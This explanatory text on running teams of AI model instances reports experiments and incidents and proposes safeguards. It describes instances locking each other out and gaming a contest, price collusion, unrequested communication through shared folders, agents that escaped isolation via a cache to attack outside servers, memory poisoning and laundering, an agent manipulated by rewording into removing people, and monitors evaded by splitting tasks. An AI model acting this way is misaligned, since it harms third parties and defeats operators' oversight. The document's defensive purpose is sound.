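Some runs ended by force, when one instance locked the others out. Others ended when all but one instance gave up, or when all three accepted a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98% somewhat overstates how well Mythos 5 avoided conflict, because in some runs one instance locked the others out before restoring their access.

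In many of the truces, the instances removed their harmful code, wrote apologies in the shared files and asked for a person to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest over which version performed best. In one such contest, the instance assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments, although no user had agreed to the contest.

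No team could have carried out all three prompts, so the experiment shows what can follow from an operator's mistake, not how often instances with a common goal fight. At least some of the instances also had administrator rights, which made it easy to lock the others out.

### Sellers that matched their prices

Instances with competing goals can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight instances sold goods that cost them all the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. If buyers choose the cheapest offer, a seller can earn more by undercutting the others. For example, if four sellers buy at 10, sell at 14 and split the buyers equally, each earns an average of 1 per buyer in the market. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 gets every buyer and earns 3.99 on each.

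The instances began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they had no direct channel, by using the public list of offers.

Anthropic counts both cases as collusion. The second is weaker evidence, because strong competition also leads to equal prices, though close to cost. The size of the margin above cost would show whether the instances were colluding or competing. Either way, closing the private channel did not make them independent, since each could still see what the others did. Similarly, withholding the Builder's message from the Checker does not help if a shared file contains the same explanation.

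### Checking the assignments

Before the first session, the operator can list everything that more than one instance can change and note what each role prompt tells its instance to do with it. For the 12 scripts, the Builder's prompt might contain "Delete each old script once you have converted it", and the Checker's "Run both versions on every test file". Each instruction is reasonable alone, but the Builder would delete the old scripts that the Checker needs to run.

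Checking the files is quicker than comparing the prompts in pairs, since ten prompts form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. The check still takes some of the operator's time, and it misses conflicts that arise later, such as when a lead gives two helpers contradictory tasks.

The prompts should therefore also specify who decides. Paliskara and colleagues found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents for different users shared a budget. In the scripts project, every prompt could include the line "The operator's rules come first, then the Planner's decisions." But the other instances may have to wait for the Planner, and they will all follow it when it is wrong.

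An instance also needs a way to stop a conflict, so its prompt could include: "If another instance undoes your change, do not repeat it. Record both instructions, ask the operator, and take another task." The disputed script then stays unfinished until the operator answers. This rule works only if the instance recognises the conflict, so each prompt should list the other instances and their jobs. Withholding administrator rights prevents instances from locking each other out, although they could still overwrite each other's files.

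### Communication that nobody requested

An operator who reads only the official messages may miss others. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether instances would write to each other without being told to. Each of five instances of one model had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each could test only a limited number of inputs per function and was scored only on its own predictions.

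In the main comparison, all five instances had the same eight functions but didn't know they were the same, and each could test eight inputs per function. The prompt said a message board was available but did not mention other instances or ask for cooperation.

Four of the 13 models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) posted nothing on the shared board. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 35 messages per run, Gemini 4 Argon 29, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 5. The board raised Argon's average score from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect and a constant guess of zero gets about 0.5. Sol gained about 0.11 and Astra about 0.10, while the other models gained little or nothing. Argon's instances often planned their tests together, but Fable's mostly posted final summaries that few other instances read.

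Eichhorn and colleagues then removed the board and put a note in a shared folder that the prompt did not mention. In the note, a fictitious "Agent 006" asked others to share their data. Sol and Astra wrote messages in the folder in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna never replied, although 149 of its 150 instances came across the note. Some Fable instances described the request as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no instance tried to communicate.

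The prompt had told the instances to explore every folder, so they were likely to find the note. But some models replied to an author they knew nothing about. They could respond the same way to a false note, though the experiment didn't test one.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran evaluations on agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents organised through a shared cache during the evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company's servers.

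An operator should list every place that two instances can both write to, including caches and temporary folders, and close the ones the team doesn't need. The rest should hold plain text that a person can read. This is somewhat less convenient, because shared caches save time. The list may also miss a place the operator doesn't know about.

### How a false note spreads

Suppose a document in the project folder wrongly states that the accounts office now puts the month first in dates. The Builder reads it and saves "Dates are now month first" in the shared notes. An attacker may have planted the document, or the error may be an honest mistake. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, points out that an attack on one session becomes a lasting problem once an agent writes the false content into memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds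 that saving and retrieving notes freely helps with long tasks but also creates more openings for planted notes.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for a chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways.

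Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server. It also passed the link to another agent, though neither a person nor the constitution had told it to.

Agents in the study also passed on good practices. One taught another how to download research papers, and one warned another that a researcher's requests looked manipulative. The agent that received the warning said it would refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in its memory files, so a later session might comply again. Ash's link to the constitution, by contrast, stayed in its memory.

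The agents used two different models, dealt with many people, could edit their own standing instructions and ran without the recommended security settings. The study shows that such failures can happen but does not establish how often they happen in general. In other tests, the agents resisted, for example when a researcher asked one to broadcast a fake system update to other agents.

Screening the text of each note may not help. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) planted false statements in an established memory benchmark, and a content screen let all 360 through. The wording of a note such as "Dates are now month first" doesn't show that it is false, so a screen would have to compare it with something outside the note, such as the accounts office's own files.

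*MemPoison* (2026) describes another gap: some entries do harm only in combination. For example, one note might say that changes with the operator's approval can skip the Checker, and another that the operator has approved all changes to date formats. A screen that reads each entry alone could accept both.

### Safeguards and their costs

The table applies seven safeguards to the shared notes of the 12 scripts.

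| Safeguard | In this project | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, time and origin on every entry | The harness adds "Builder, session 3, after reading `docs/notice.txt`" | Tokens in every context that loads the entry | A false statement from a trusted author |
| Separate spaces | Private drafts, shared notes and standing instructions are in different folders | Discoveries reach the others later | A false entry in the shared folder |
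| Limits on standing instructions | Instances propose common rules, and only the operator adds them | New rules wait for the operator | An ordinary note that instances treat as a rule |
| Logs | The harness keeps every version of a note and records who read it | Storage, and time to search | Anything written outside the logged places |
| Automatic monitoring | A program or another model checks commands and new entries | Delays, tokens and false alarms | Steps that look harmless one at a time |
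| Human review | The operator approves common rules and irreversible actions | The operator's time | Errors that a tired or uninformed reader accepts |
| Correction | The operator withdraws the false entry and orders new checks | Repeated work | Copies of the claim in different words |

The harness should write the author's name itself, because an instance could give a wrong one, and some instances in the language experiment disguised their work. Names that people choose are also unreliable. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed in the original channel, where it could compare user numbers, but in a new private channel it accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request.

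Teams also need a separate identifier for each instance, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Otherwise, someone reading the log can't tell two Builders apart. Reid and colleagues also suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. In the AI Village, such a label would have shown that an agent had made the empty mailing-list file itself.

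Recording the origin is harder when an instance puts outside text into its own words. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, because the new note looks like the agent's own harmless memory. It argues that a trusted monitor should record the true origin, and that rewording a note should never raise its authority.

A harness can approximate this by labeling each note with every outside document the session had read before writing it. This catches the Builder's date note but also marks all the Builder's correct notes as doubtful. If a label takes 25 tokens, the labels on 20 entries use 500 of the 2,000 tokens available for notes, so the harness may have to show short codes and keep the details in the log.

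Instances can also give more weight to notes from trusted sources. In *Utility Under Attack*, ranking notes by source still worked when most of the untrusted material was harmless, but in another test it was no better than no defence. Ranking also can't stop a false claim from a trusted instance. *Utility Under Attack* also recommends measuring how useful the memory remains and how many good entries a detector rejects, since a memory that rejects everything contains no false notes but is useless.

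### Permissions and isolation

An instance without permission to do something may get another instance to do it. Suppose the Planner can edit the common rules and the Builder can't. The Builder could ask the Planner to add the false date rule, and the Planner might assume the request is authorised. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each helper only the permissions its task needs and checking authority again before every sensitive action. The extra checks slow the team down, and they don't help if the person who approves the rule believes the same false document.

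When the operator approves a rule, the harness should copy its text into the standing instructions. With a link like Ash's, anyone who can edit the page can later change the rule. The copy may become outdated, so someone has to check it from time to time.

The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November worked under stricter isolation. According to Martin, none of the 1,000 instances had internet access. The only connection out of their virtual machines was a gateway, which passed on calls to the model and requests to the shared code and database. The classifier checked commands before they ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.

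This arrangement limits the damage an instance can do outside the project, but it also prevents the instance from looking anything up online. A false note can still spread inside the project, because all the instances share a database. Lean would reject a false proof, but not a note that wrongly described a promising method as hopeless.

### What monitors miss

Forkast, a news site, gives figures for a similar classifier in Claude Code. It blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of overeager actions, meaning those that went further than the user wanted. At these rates, a session of 500 harmless commands would have two blocked by mistake, and 1,000 such sessions would have 2,000. If a team attempted ten overeager actions and the classifier judged each independently, the probability of stopping all ten would be

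0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

A second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. A situation that leads one instance to misbehave may also lead other instances of the same model to misbehave, including a monitor. A different model adds cost and may be less capable.

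Monitors also have to look at the team as a whole. Anderson cites a hacking group that got past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude instances. In the scripts project, one instance might loosen a test and another might then save code that passes only the loosened test. To catch this, a monitor would have to read both changes together, but reading everything takes many tokens.

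### Human review and correction

People can judge things that a monitor can't, but they can't keep up with the instances. Forkast reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign of fatigue, though most of the requests may simply have been harmless. Running Claude Code in an isolated environment reduced prompts by 84%, which leaves a reviewer more time for the rest.

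Reid and colleagues recommend setting a limit on how much each reviewer has to check and pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest testing reviewers with deliberate errors. For the 12 scripts, the harness could insert ten false rules into the operator's approval queue over several weeks. The harness must keep these rules out of the shared notes, even if the operator approves them. Ten errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's success rate. If a reviewer catches seven, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 89%.

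Asking another instance to confirm a claim is a poor substitute for checking an independent source. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents received an email saying that someone had stolen their owner's chat account. They rightly suspected a trick, but checked by asking that same account whether it was genuine. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support. For the date rule, the reviewer should ask the accounts office directly instead of consulting the document the Builder read.

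Once the office confirms that the day still comes first in dates, the operator can restore everything to its state before session 3. This removes the false rule and every copy of it, but also the correct work done since. Withdrawing only the entry preserves that work, but the harness then has to trace the rule's effects through the log.
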